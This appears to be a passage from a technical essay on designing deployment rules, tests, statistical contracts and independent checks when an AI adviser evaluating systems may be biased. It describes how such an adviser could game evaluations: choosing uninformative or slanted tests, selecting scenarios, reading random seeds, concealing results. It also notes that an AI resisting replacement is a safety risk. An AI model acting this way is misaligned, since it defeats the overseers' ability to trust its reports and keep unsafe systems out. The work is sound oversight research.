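No other rule does better if it lets her deployment rate depend on the test. If she deploys more often after a good test, an adviser that strongly prefers declining will choose the uninformative test to get the lower rate. If she deploys less often after a good test, an adviser that strongly prefers deployment will avoid the good test. The bonus has no upper limit, so the adviser's share in her payoff can never outweigh it. A rule therefore protects her against every bias only if it keeps the rate the same for all tests, and the best such rule is a quota. Bergemann and colleagues also prove that asking the adviser to report its bias and its feasible tests would not help her.

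If the decision-maker maximises her worst-case payoff instead of minimising her worst-case regret, her best quota is to decide as she would with no evidence. Here she would never approve anything, which guarantees her a payoff of zero and makes the adviser useless.

### How much the quota owes to its assumptions

The gain from 0.30 to 0.26 is small, and most of the difficulty comes from not knowing which way the adviser leans. The table compares the rules for an adviser that strongly favours deployment but also cares a little about how the systems turn out. The last two columns give the decision-maker's worst-case regret if she knows that the adviser leans towards deployment and if it might lean either way.

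| Rule | Value if any test is feasible | Value if the best test reaches 0.95 | Value if no test is informative | Worst-case regret, lean known | Worst-case regret, lean unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to each result, or always decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Announced bar of 0.97 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Announced bar of 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Secret bar between 0.9 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
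| Quota of 4.3% | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

If she is confident that the adviser leans towards deployment, the secret bar is far better than the quota in every column but the last. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers biases in both directions. An adviser biased towards declining can defeat any bar by running an uninformative test, and only the quota offers some protection against it. A company worried about a bias towards deployment should therefore use a bar. A quota makes more sense if the company has no idea what bias its training has produced.

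A quota also works only if the adviser cares at least slightly about the outcome. If it cares only about the decision, a quota leaves it indifferent between all its tests, and it might pick the worst one. Bergemann and colleagues show that if the adviser breaks ties against the decision-maker, the best quota is again zero, meaning that she never approves. The same is true if the adviser's preferences can depend on the state in any way at all, as they would for an AI that wanted unsafe systems in particular to be released, which is the kind of adviser people worry about most.

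The decision-maker can do much better if she knows more about which tests are feasible. Suppose she knows that every test the adviser can run is at least as informative as the one that passes one unsafe system in 21. She then no longer has to fear deploying systems blindly, so the best quota rises from 4.3% to about 23%, and her worst-case regret falls from 0.26 to about 0.07.

### What a quota means for a single deployment

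Bergemann and colleagues give examples of quotas that apply across many cases, such as dismissing 10% of the staff in each division or recommending surgery for 30% of borderline patients. For a single deployment decision, a quota of 4.3% can only be a lottery. The decision-maker deploys the system with a probability of one in seven if the adviser runs a perfect test and the system passes, and with a probability of 4.3% even if the adviser has no informative test.

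It is hard to imagine that a company's board would let a die roll keep it from using a system proven safe, or that a regulator would accept a die roll as the reason for releasing a system nobody could evaluate. Outsiders also couldn't tell from a single outcome whether the company had followed its rule.

Quotas are more natural where similar decisions recur, such as when AI agents submit code changes or request extra permissions, and anyone can then count the approvals. The decision-maker also needs less from the evidence than she would with a bar, because she can fill the quota by ranking the candidates, without knowing how likely each one is to be safe. Bergemann and colleagues add that a company can log and audit the instructions, data sources, tools and scoring rules an AI agent uses in an evaluation, even if it can't tell how informative they are.

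However, a quota helps only if the candidates differ from each other. If 210 versions of a model either all share a dangerous flaw or all lack it, a quota of nine means deploying nine versions in both cases, and even a perfect test can't help. A quota on new frontier models would have this problem, because a company trains them in similar ways and releases them only a few times a year.

A cap on approvals would be easier to defend, because it never forces her to deploy anything. Suppose she deploys at most 15% of systems, and only when the posterior is at least 0.9. An adviser that can fill the cap with its best test gets no more deployments by choosing a worse one. If the adviser leans towards deployment and cares slightly about the outcome, her worst-case regret is 0.15, about the same as with an announced bar of 0.95. Like the bars, a cap does not protect her against an adviser that wants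 her to decline.

### Charging the adviser for a test

The rules described so far change what the adviser gains from a good result. Statisticians have developed a different kind of commitment, in which the adviser also loses something if the result is bad.

In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) consider a drug company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that does not. A trial costs the company $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it stays away. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average, so it has reason to run the trial. With 20 times as many ineffective drugs as effective ones, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective,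 even though the trial is just as accurate, because companies with ineffective drugs would now choose to run it.

The remedy is a statistical contract. The regulator publishes a list of reward rules, each of which sets how much profit the company may earn for each possible trial result. The company picks one, pays for the trial, and collects the reward for the result. Bates and colleagues call the contract incentive-aligned if a company with a bad product can't expect to earn back more than it paid under any rule on the list.

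This condition matches a statistical concept called the e-value, a non-negative score that averages at most 1 when the product is bad. A contract is incentive-aligned exactly when every reward on the list is the fee multiplied by an e-value. Suppose a test passes every safe system and one in 21 unsafe systems. A score of 21 for a pass and 0 for a fail is an e-value, because an unsafe system scores 21 × 1/21 = 1 on average. An adviser that pays a fee of 1 and receives this score as its reward breaks even on average on an unsafe system and makes a profit of 20 on a safe one.

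Bates and colleagues prove that incentive-aligned contracts are the only ones that give the regulator the best worst-case result when she has no idea how many products are bad. If bad products are very common, any contract that makes them profitable will attract enough of them to outweigh the good ones. This is an advantage over the approval bars, which all require her to know the prior.

If the regulator allows every incentive-aligned reward rule, a company that knows its product is good will choose an all-or-nothing reward. It then faces a test whose false approval rate equals the fee divided by the value of approval. With a $10 million fee and an approval worth $1 billion, that rate is 1%. The right standard of evidence therefore depends on how much the applicant stands to gain, and a standard that ordinarily deters companies from submitting products they know are ineffective may fail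 when approval is unusually valuable. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of US drug approval in which trials cost $50 million in total. Requiring two successful trials makes a placebo unprofitable if approval is worth $10 billion, but at $100 billion a placebo earns $13 million on average. If only one of two trials must succeed, a placebo earns an average of $444 million even at $10 billion.

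Two later papers study how applicants respond. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let applicants choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. Applicants with ineffective products who enter run the smallest trial allowed, because chance affects its result the most. A stricter standard keeps more of them out, but it can also deter applicants with effective products that would earn little. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) design menus in which each option combines a standard of evidence with a fee and a reward, so that an applicant reveals how confident it is by the option it picks. The regulator can then apply the best standard for each level of confidence, at almost no extra expense.

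### Contracts for an adviser that adapts as it goes

An AI agent usually runs a series of tests rather than one planned trial, changing something after each result, and it can stop whenever the results look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, October 2026) extends the contracts to this situation. The adviser pays once at the start, and may then choose each step based on earlier results and stop at any time. Bates and colleagues also allowed several rounds, but they had to fix the number in advance.

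The extension replaces the e-value with an e-process, a running score that averages at most 1 for a bad product no matter when the adviser decides to stop. Chugg and colleagues prove that when the adviser collects its reward at the end, a contract deters bad products if and only if the reward is the fee multiplied by an e-process.

Such a score can be treated as money that the adviser bets on each run. Suppose the adviser bets half its current score each time that the system will pass, at odds that return 21 times the stake. A pass multiplies the score by 0.5 + 0.5 × 21 = 11, and a fail halves it. For an unsafe system with a one-in-21 chance of passing, the score stays the same on average. An adviser that runs the test ten times and gets a single pass can no longer gain by reporting only that pass. Its score is 11 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.02, so it loses 98% of its fee. If the pass comes first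 and the adviser stops there, it keeps a score of 11, but the odds are set so that stopping early doesn't raise the average score for an unsafe system.

The decision-maker can also pay in instalments, for example by widening a system's permitted uses as evidence accumulates. She can't take these rewards back if later results are bad, so she has to budget for them. The chance that a bad product's e-process ever reaches a score of *a* is at most 1/*a*. A payment of 10 at a score of 20 therefore averages at most 0.5 per bad product, as does a payment of 50 at a score of 100. Together, these payments use the whole budget from a fee of 1.

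### What an AI could pay

Drug companies lose money when a trial fails, but an AI adviser has no money to lose. If it spends $10,000 of computing time on a test, the company that runs the AI pays. Chugg and colleagues interpret the fee broadly, to include the effort of setting up the experiment and getting approval for it, as well as the opportunities forgone. Any of these could deter an AI, but only if its behaviour responds to the loss.

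The company could impose a fee through training by subtracting from the adviser's reward for each system it submits and adding to it for each pass. With the one-in-21 test, the deduction has to be at least 4.8% of what a deployment is worth to the adviser. That is easy to arrange if the adviser wants deployments only because its training rewarded them. If it wants them for some other reason, the company doesn't know what a deployment is worth to it, and the deduction may be far too small or may not matter to it at all. The drug worth $100 billion raises the same problem, but a regulator can at least estimate a drug's sales.

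A second possibility is to ration submissions. The adviser could get ten a year, for example, and a failed test would use one up. An adviser that wants deployments will not want to waste its chances of getting them. But this only deters an adviser that has something better to submit. If all its systems are unsafe, its best plan is to submit ten of them, which gives it a 39% chance that at least one will pass. Rationing limits the damage that such an adviser can do, but gives it no reason to submit fewer.

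The company could also penalize a failed test by replacing the adviser with another model. How well this works depends on whether the adviser cares about keeping its role. Developers may not want it to care, since an AI that acts to avoid replacement is itself a safety problem.

Charging the company may be more practical. A regulator or an insurer could require a deposit for each system the company submits and keep the deposit if the system fails. The company does respond to money, and it can act on that incentive by retraining the adviser, replacing it or checking its tests before paying. But the deposit helps only if the company would rather not deploy an unsafe system or can't profit from one that wrongly passes.

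Whoever pays the fee, the contract depends on an accurate estimate of how often unsafe systems pass. A score of 21 for a pass is fair if one unsafe system in 21 passes. If the adviser has picked scenarios that one in seven passes, the average payout for an unsafe system is three times its fee, and the contract attracts the systems it was supposed to keep out. Announced and secret bars depend on the same estimate, which the decision-maker is more likely to know for a test she has chosen herself.

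## The view that the decision-maker should choose or randomise the experiments

The decision-maker bears the loss when an unsafe system is deployed, so she has a reason to choose a test that would reveal whether the system is safe. An adviser that only wants deployments has no such reason, because it doesn't bear the loss.

The decision-maker could require a particular test, randomly replace the adviser's test with her own, or draw cases at random for a kind of test that the adviser picks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner took the first approach when they scored their agents' training methods on benchmarks that the agents could not change.

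### Requiring a test

Suppose the decision-maker requires a test that all safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass. After seeing the result, the adviser may run any further tests it likes, as long as she sees them too.

A pass on her test raises her posterior from 0.3 to 0.68, below her bar of 0.9. The adviser then adds a second test, which passes every safe system and 24% of the unsafe ones that passed the first. A system that passes both is exactly 90% likely to be safe, so she deploys it. Together the two tests pass one unsafe system in 21, just as the adviser's preferred test would, so she gains nothing by choosing the first test.

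Now suppose the required test passes only 1% of unsafe systems. A pass raises her probability that the system is safe to 0.977 and she deploys straight away, so the adviser has no reason to add another test. After a fail she knows that the system is unsafe, and no further test can change that. Her expected payoff is 0.3 − 9 × 0.007, or about 0.24 per decision, which is 79% of the value of perfect information.

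In both cases she gets the same value as she would from the required test alone. If the result leaves her below the bar, the adviser's additions bring her exactly to it, where deploying is worth no more to her than declining. If the result puts her above the bar, the adviser stops. A required test that passes a share f of unsafe systems is therefore worth 0.3 − 6.3f when f is below 1/21, and zero otherwise.

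The same holds if the required test fails some safe systems. Suppose it passes 80% of safe systems and no unsafe ones. Of 2,100 candidates, 630 are safe and 504 pass. The adviser retests the failures and gets another 140 deployed, of which 126 are safe and 14 unsafe. The decision-maker gains 1 from each safe system and loses 9 on each unsafe one, so the extra deployments add 126 − 126 = 0. Her total is still 504, or 0.24 per candidate.

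An announced bar of 0.977 would also be worth 0.24 to the decision-maker, but she would have to turn down systems that she wanted to deploy. If she can insist on a test instead, she can respond to the results as she sees fit. She also has to see every experiment the adviser adds. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the adviser may run more experiments after the first result, and the decision-maker learns of one only if the adviser discloses it, so she has to allow for results that it may have concealed.

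### Putting the required test last

The order of the tests can matter more than their accuracy. For example, a crude required test might pass 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If it comes first and the adviser may add more tests, it has no value to the decision-maker, because a pass raises her posterior probability that the system is safe only to 0.63. The alternative is to make the adviser go first, knowing that the crude test will follow and that no test may come after it.

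The adviser could aim to get a system deployed whenever it passes both tests. The crude test would then wrongly fail a fifth of the safe systems, with no chance of a retest, and the decision-maker would deploy at most 26.7% of the time. The adviser could instead make its own test so strict that she would deploy a system that passed it even if the system failed the crude test. The strict test can pass only one in 84 unsafe systems, and it leads to deployment 30.8% of the time. The adviser therefore prefers the strict test, which gives her 0.225 per decision. The presence of the crude test recovers 75% of the value of perfect information, even though its result never changes her decision.

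This result is fragile. If the best feasible test passes one unsafe system in 44, the adviser can't be strict enough, so it goes back to the other plan and the decision-maker gets nothing. She also gets nothing if the required test fails only 5% of safe systems, because it then poses too little risk to the adviser. A decision-maker who doesn't know which tests are feasible would be unwise to rely on the order of the tests, and should look for a required test that is good enough by itself.

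### Replacing the adviser's test at random

Designing good tests takes skilled people, and the decision-maker may have enough of them for only some decisions. Suppose she replaces the adviser's test with a perfect one in a random 10% of cases. She gains 0.30 on average in those cases and nothing in the rest, so her average gain is 0.03 per decision before costs. More generally, replacing the test with probability q gains her an average of 0.3q per decision.

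The lottery does not change which test the adviser chooses. When the decision-maker replaces the test, the adviser's choice has no effect on the outcome, so the adviser picks whatever serves it best in the cases where its own test runs, which is the same test as before. By contrast, a tax authority that audits 10% of returns also makes taxpayers more honest on the other 90%, because those who hide income risk a penalty. The adviser is hiding nothing that the lottery could expose, since the decision-maker already knows that its test passes one unsafe system in 21. The secret bar did change the adviser's choice, because it applied to the test that the adviser ran.

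*An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) contains a related model of fact-checking with the same feature. When there are two states and the chance of a check is known, it reduces to a 2022 model by Ederer and Min, in which the decision-maker learns the true state with a given probability. With the stakes used here, learning the truth 10% of the time would again be worth 0.03.

Since the value rises in proportion to q, no intermediate rate of replacement is ideal. The decision-maker should use a perfect test every time if it costs her less than 0.30, and never if it costs more. A lottery is useful mainly for rationing a limited supply of good tests. Even then, she would do better to use them on the decisions with the most at stake, unless the adviser could respond by sending its worst systems to the decisions she doesn't test.

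The decision-maker could also draw the test at random from a list, but only if someone other than the adviser wrote the list. An adviser that wrote it could include 20 versions of its favourite test.

### Drawing the cases at random

Many AI evaluations consist of a large number of scenarios, and an adviser can slant a test by choosing which ones to use. Suppose every unsafe system misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios in a large library, though not always in the same ones. A system passes if it behaves well in every scenario drawn. With 29 random scenarios, an unsafe system passes 0.9²⁹ = 4.7% of the time. This is barely below the threshold of one in 21, so the test is worth almost nothing. With 44 scenarios, the rate falls to 1% and the test is worth 0.24. If an AI agent runs the scenarios, the extra 15 may cost very little.

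The lottery protects her only against slanted choices within the library. An adviser that wrote the library could fill it with scenarios in which most unsafe systems behave safely. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (*Persuasion Bias in Science*, 2017) cite a similar problem in an energy-saving programme that Allcott studied across 111 randomised trials covering more than 8 million Americans. The first trials tended to take place where the programme worked best, and it had less effect at later sites, so even with that much data it was hard to estimate the average effect for the whole population.

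Experimenters have also found ways around random assignment. In the 17th century the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont proposed a contest in which he and his rivals would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, so that neither side could choose the healthier ones, then treat them by their different methods and compare the number of funerals. In the British streptomycin trial of 1948, sealed envelopes hid each patient's group from doctors until they had admitted the patient. Di Tillio and colleagues report that some later investigators held such envelopes up to the light, and that trials with poor concealment found effects about 40% larger.

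An AI agent could do the equivalent by reading the random seed before deciding which systems to submit. The decision-maker should therefore draw the cases after the adviser has fixed everything else.

### When a slanted sample helps her

Di Tillio and colleagues show that whether a departure from a random sample hurts the decision-maker depends on what the adviser manipulates and on how demanding the decision-maker is.

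In their model, a researcher tests a drug on one patient in one of two cities. In each city, the drug either does nothing or improves every patient's health by one point. Without the drug, a patient's health is either 0 or 1. The decision-maker sees only the treated patient's final health, which is 0, 1 or 2. She approves the drug if she expects its average effect across both cities to meet her threshold. The researcher always wants approval. The decision-maker knows which kind of manipulation he can use and takes it into account.

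The table gives the results when every possibility is equally likely and the decision-maker's bar for approval is 0.7. When she approves, her value per decision is the expected effect minus 0.7.

| What the researcher does | Effect she expects after a score of 2 | How often she approves | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the city and patient at random | 0.75 | 25% | 0.0125 |
| Learns the drug's effect in one city, and avoids that city if the drug fails there | 0.67 | never | 0 |
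| Learns one patient's health, and treats someone else if that patient is unhealthy | 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.0188 |
| Treats a patient in each city and reports the better result | 0.71 | 43.8% | 0.0063 |

The decision-maker gains when the researcher favours healthy patients for treatment, which Di Tillio and colleagues call selective assignment. Only a healthy patient on a working drug can score 2, so treating healthier patients makes a working drug easier to recognise. Selective sampling, in which the researcher favours the better city, has the opposite effect. She can infer less about the other city from a score of 2, because the researcher may have avoided that city on purpose. She therefore stops approving altogether, and both sides would be better off if the researcher could prove that he had not looked in advance.

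A decision-maker with a low bar gains from selective sampling and loses from selective assignment. With these numbers, adding an untreated patient for comparison removes the loss. But the bar for deploying AI systems is high, so she should worry most about where a test takes place and which results she sees.

In *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018), the same three economists, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, later asked whether a few hand-picked observations can be more informative to the decision-maker than the same number of random ones. In their model, each observation is the true effect plus some noise, and the researcher reports the highest few out of a larger number. The selected observations are more informative than random ones if the noise follows a normal distribution, less informative if it follows an exponential distribution, which has a thicker upper tail, and equally informative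 if it follows a Gumbel distribution.

With normal noise, the best of ten draws has a standard deviation only 59% of a single draw's. Once the decision-maker subtracts the boost she expects from selection, she has a more precise reading than one random draw would have given her. With exponential noise, the standard deviation of the best of ten is 24% larger than a single draw's. With Gumbel noise, selection only adds a constant, which she can subtract.

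The decision-maker can have a reason to let a researcher select which results to report, since a researcher who may report the best ones has more reason to collect many. But she needs to know how many results the researcher chose from, and Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about this tends to hurt her. An AI agent can easily run thousands of trials, and she may not know how many it ran. A random sample is safer unless she has a reliable log of the trials and knows how the noise is distributed.

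### Randomising for a sceptical audience

A decision-maker who fully trusts her own prior gains nothing by choosing between designs at random, because a random choice can at most match the design that is best under her prior.

*Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* (Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg, 2016) gives the example of a school superintendent who can place one child in a private school and another in a public school. She has always believed that family background determines results, but is now open to the idea that schooling does. Her most informative experiment sends a poor child to the private school and a privileged child to the public one. If the poor child does much better, she will change her mind. A lottery might put the privileged child in the private school, and she would learn very little.

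A colleague who suspects that public schools harm privileged children would find the same result ambiguous. In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) model an experimenter who has to satisfy such sceptics. She gives weight λ to the outcome she expects under her own prior, and weight 1 − λ to the expected outcome under the least favourable prior in her audience.

A standard randomised trial with N participants leads to a success rate within √(1/N) of the best achievable, whatever the prior. Any fixed design falls short by at least (1 − λ)ξ, where ξ is how much a sceptic would lose from not knowing the results for the people and treatments left out of the experiment, even if everything else were measured perfectly.

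In one example from Banerjee and colleagues, ξ is 1/8. If the audience gets half the weight, a fixed design loses at least 0.0625, and randomising is sure to be better with more than 256 participants. If the audience gets a tenth of the weight, the threshold is 6,400 participants. Randomising is therefore not worthwhile when observations are scarce or the experimenter has few people to convince. Early drug trials for toxicity, for example, use small groups of healthy volunteers and do not randomise. A company that can afford only a few long runs of an AI agent has similar reasons to choose them by hand.

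Banerjee and colleagues also doubt that distrust of the experimenter explains randomisation. They argue that a regulator with a single prior would rather mandate a specific assignment. On this view, a decision-maker should deal with a biased adviser by requiring a particular test, and use a lottery when people disagree about which test to require. But the sealed envelopes suggest that a lottery can also help against a biased adviser. A fixed assignment is safe only if the adviser can't exploit it, and a doctor who knows which group the next patient will join can exploit it by choosing whom to admit.

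A random draw can produce unbalanced groups, so many experimenters draw again until they get a balanced one. Banerjee and colleagues show that choosing among K draws leads to a loss of at most 2√(ln K/N) relative to the best decision, where N is the number of participants. With 1,000 participants, this limit is 0.14 for 100 draws and 0.19 for 10,000, compared with 0.03 for a single draw. If the number of draws grows exponentially with the sample, the experimenter is in effect choosing the assignment by hand, and a larger sample no longer removes the loss. As a rule of thumb, they suggest no more than 100 draws, or N draws if N is smaller.

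The limit holds whatever the reason for preferring one draw to another, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest letting funders or communities choose. A decision-maker could give an adviser the same limited discretion in a large experiment, but it would be dangerous in a small one. If the adviser can predict how a system will behave, letting it choose among ten draws of 44 scenarios raises an unsafe system's chance of passing from 1% to 9%, which makes the test worthless to the decision-maker.

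### Evidence from sponsored drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and other parties sometimes test the same drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) used this overlap to study antidepressants and antipsychotics. All the trials in the study were double-blind and randomised.

A drug appeared 49% more effective against the same comparison drugs when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when someone else did (a difference of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35). It was also 43% more likely to show a statistically significant improvement and 73% more likely to be the most effective drug in the trial. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

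Most of this gap comes from selective publication. Sponsors were more likely to publish a trial if their own drug did well, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller among preregistered trials. Sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar lengths, doses and patients, and Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors chose these features to favour their drugs. They may still have slanted the design in ways that the data do not record.

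Because the study compares trials with the same set of drugs, its estimate leaves out any advantage from choosing a weak competitor. Oostrom finds that companies select worse comparison drugs, which is the study's clearest sign of sponsors steering through their choice of experiment. Randomly assigning patients doesn't prevent this, but requiring a particular comparison could. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that companies test new antidepressants against both a placebo and the current standard treatment.

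### Whether she knows enough to choose

An adviser that has worked on a system for months may understand it far better than the decision-maker does. She may require a test that nobody can run, in which case she deploys nothing, or one that is too weak to help her, such as the test that passes 20% of unsafe systems.

The decision-maker may also be unable to tell a weak test from a strong one. To be 95% confident that a test passes at most 1% of unsafe systems, she would have to see it catch 299 unsafe systems in a row. She would probably need to create most of these systems by training models to misbehave, and they might be easier to catch than systems that became unsafe by accident.

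*Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) examines a case where the adviser can run any test up to some level of accuracy that only it knows. If the decision-maker knew that level, she could require the best test. Since she doesn't, she lets the adviser choose the test under a rule that combines a minimum standard with a cap on approvals. She approves the most promising results first and stops when she reaches the cap or when no remaining result meets the standard. This rule makes use of the adviser's knowledge of what is feasible, but it also means she turns away some good systems.

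Requiring a test also lets the decision-maker use the adviser's knowledge, provided the adviser may add other tests. A well-meaning adviser can then run a better test that a rule allowing only one fixed test would have excluded, and with a misaligned adviser she still gets the value of her own test. The requirement adds only the time that her test takes.

Her knowledge of the test also goes out of date. If developers use a required test to guide training, their systems may learn to pass it without becoming safer. A rise in the false-pass rate from 1% to 5% would reduce the test's value from 0.24 to zero. Drawing new scenarios from a private library slows this learning, but someone other than the adviser has to keep writing them.

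## The view that the decision-maker should gather independent evidence

The decision-maker could wait for the adviser's result and pay for her own check only if that result leaves her in doubt, rather than require a test of every system. This option can protect her even if she never uses it, because the adviser designs its test knowing that she could run a check.

### How an unused check improves the adviser's test

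Suppose that after seeing the adviser's result, the decision-maker can check for certain whether the system is safe, and that each check lowers her payoff by 0.1. Without an adviser, she would check every system and deploy the 30% that are safe, for an average payoff of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.20 per decision.

If the adviser runs its favourite test, a pass raises the decision-maker's posterior that the system is safe to 0.9. Deploying is then worth nothing to her, but checking first is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she checks and catches the unsafe systems that passed the test. To get her to deploy without checking, the adviser has to give her stronger evidence. At a posterior of x, deploying straight away is worth 10x − 9 and checking first is worth x − 0.1. These are equal when x is 8.9/9, or about 0.989.

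The adviser's best choice is a test that raises her posterior to exactly that level. It passes every safe system and one unsafe system in 208. She then deploys 30.3% of the time and never runs a check. Her expected payoff is 3 − 2.7/0.989, or about 0.27 per decision, which is 90% of the value of perfect information. The adviser prefers this to being checked, because a perfect check would limit deployments to 30%.

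Unlike an announced bar, the decision-maker's threat to check is credible even if she does not commit to it in advance. At a posterior of 0.95, checking is worth 0.85 to her and deploying is worth 0.5, so it is in her own interest to check.

A check can help even when it costs too much to use on its own. At a price of 0.5, checking an untested system loses the decision-maker 0.2 on average, but after the system passes the adviser's favourite test, the same check is worth 0.4 to her. To keep her from checking, the adviser has to raise her posterior to 0.944, which gains her 0.14 per decision. A perfect check has some influence at any price below 0.9.

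The decision-maker does need to be able to wait for the result of the adviser's test before gathering her own information. In *Interim Information Acquisition in Bayesian Persuasion*, Miyahara and Tsujita study a decision-maker who sees the test's design but has to gather her own information before she sees the result. In the deployment example, the adviser would then only have to make its test as valuable to her as the check, which requires a posterior of 0.964. She would get 0.20 instead of 0.27.

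### Why the adviser forestalls checking

In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) prove a general version of this result. Their decision-maker can buy any experiment after seeing the adviser's result. She pays a price λ for each unit by which the experiment is expected to reduce her uncertainty, measured for example by entropy. The adviser's own experiments are free.

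There is then always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker buys no experiments. If she would run an experiment after some result of the adviser's test, the adviser could include that experiment in the test. She would end up with the same beliefs and make the same decisions, so the adviser would lose nothing. She would also have no reason to buy more, because under this pricing rule she never wants to continue experimenting from a belief at which she would have chosen to stop.

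Cheaper information never helps the adviser, which has to provide enough evidence to keep her from buying more. With two states and two actions, as in the deployment example, it helps the decision-maker or leaves her as well off as before. (The proof assumes that the adviser can benefit from persuasion at every price, and rules out certain ties.)

With more than two actions, making information easier to acquire can hurt the decision-maker. In the counterexample from Matysková and Montes, the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and she chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. Her ideal action is twice the state, while the adviser's ideal is for her action to equal the state. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. If she knew the state, she would choose −2 or 2, which is too extreme for the adviser. It therefore leaves her just uncertain enough to choose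 −1 or 1.

If she can't buy information, the adviser leaves a 12.5% chance that the state is the opposite of what the evidence suggests. At that point the moderate and extreme actions look equally good to her, which is when extra information is most useful. If she can buy it, the adviser has to tell her less, so that the moderate action is more clearly her best choice. The table applies their solution at several prices.

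| Price of information (λ) | Remaining chance that the evidence points the wrong way | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot buy any | 12.5% | 2.00 |
| 15 | 15.6% | 2.25 |
| 6 | 20.8% | 2.67 |
| Below about 6 | 0% | 0 |

At the lowest prices, the decision-maker would always buy enough information to choose an extreme action. The adviser can no longer prevent this, so it reveals everything to make sure she at least picks the right extreme.

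Release decisions often have more than two options. A company might release a system to everyone, release it to a few customers, or keep it in-house. An adviser that favoured a limited release might have a similar reason to keep the company uncertain, in which case cheaper checks could make the company worse off.

Even with only two actions, cheaper checks can leave decision-makers worse off if the adviser has to pay for its evidence, as an AI agent might if it had a budget for computing time. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) studies decision-makers who can each pay for a perfect check, at a price that varies from person to person. Suppose the good state has a prior probability of 10%, a wrong decision causes a loss of 1, and the average price of a check is 0.5. If evidence costs the adviser 2.5 times the variance it creates in the decision-makers'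 beliefs, the adviser runs a test that either raises their probability of the good state to 50% or lowers it to zero. If the average price of a check then halves, the adviser stops providing evidence and relies on them to discover the good cases themselves. They check twice as often, but their average loss, including what they spend on checks, rises from 0.075 to 0.09.

### Checks that the adviser can exploit

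A real check also makes mistakes. Suppose the decision-maker's check still costs 0.1 and passes every safe system, but misses 5% of unsafe ones at random. If x is her posterior probability that the system is safe, checking it and deploying it if it passes is worth x − 9 × 0.05 × (1 − x) − 0.1 = 1.45x − 0.55. She prefers this to declining if x is above 0.379, and to deploying straight away if x is below 0.988.

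The adviser could prevent the check by raising the decision-maker's posterior that the system is safe to 0.988, which would lead to deployment 30.4% of the time. But it does better with a test that passes every safe system and 70% of unsafe ones. A pass on this test raises her posterior only to 0.379, just high enough to make the check worth running.

Out of 210 candidates, 63 safe systems and about 103 unsafe ones pass the adviser's test and go on to the check. The check catches 98 of the unsafe ones and misses 5. The decision-maker therefore deploys 68 systems, or 32.5% of the total. She gains 63 from the safe ones and loses 46 on the unsafe ones and 17 on the checks, for a net gain of zero.

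With a 5% error rate, the check lets through one unsafe system in 20, so the adviser gains by sending it as many doubtful systems as the decision-maker is willing to check. The adviser would gain nothing by doing this if the check were perfect. At a price of 0.1, the adviser prefers to forestall the check only if it misses fewer than about one unsafe system in 700. If the miss rate is between that level and 3.2%, the decision-maker gets only what the check would be worth without the adviser, and if it is above 3.2%, she gets nothing.

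The theorem about forestalling assumes that the decision-maker can buy as much or as little information as she wants. It doesn't apply here because a fixed check gives her a set amount, and she can't pay for a closer look at the systems that pass. Matysková and Montes give an example in which a buyer's check is right 80% of the time. The buyer does better when the check has a moderate price than when it is almost free.

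In *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020) find a similar effect for certifiers, who combine what applicants disclose with their own tests. A certifier may prefer to commit to a more expensive or less accurate testing technology, because applicants then disclose more. The deployment example shows the effect of price. Each entry is the decision-maker's value per decision.

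| Price of the check | Perfect check, no adviser | Perfect check, with the adviser | Check that misses 5%, with the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

If the imperfect check costs more than about 0.34, she uses it only on systems that already look fairly promising. The adviser has to screen out so many unsafe systems first that the few that the check misses no longer make up for those it screened out, so it goes back to forestalling the check.

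She can get the same protection at the lower price by limiting when she checks. The 2019 version of *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* suggests that approvers could benefit from committing to simple testing rules. One such rule is to check only systems she would otherwise deploy, meaning those with a posterior of at least 0.9. The adviser then can't use the check to get doubtful systems deployed, so the adviser raises her posterior to 0.988 and she gets 0.27, even though the check misses 5% of unsafe systems. But this rule requires commitment, because at a posterior of 0.6 she would have to decline to check even though checking would be worth 0.32 to her.

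### When the adviser does not know what she can check

The adviser can tailor its test to the decision-maker's check only if it knows the check's price and miss rate. An adviser that doesn't know them might judge each experiment by the most damaging extra information she could receive, as the adviser does in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*.

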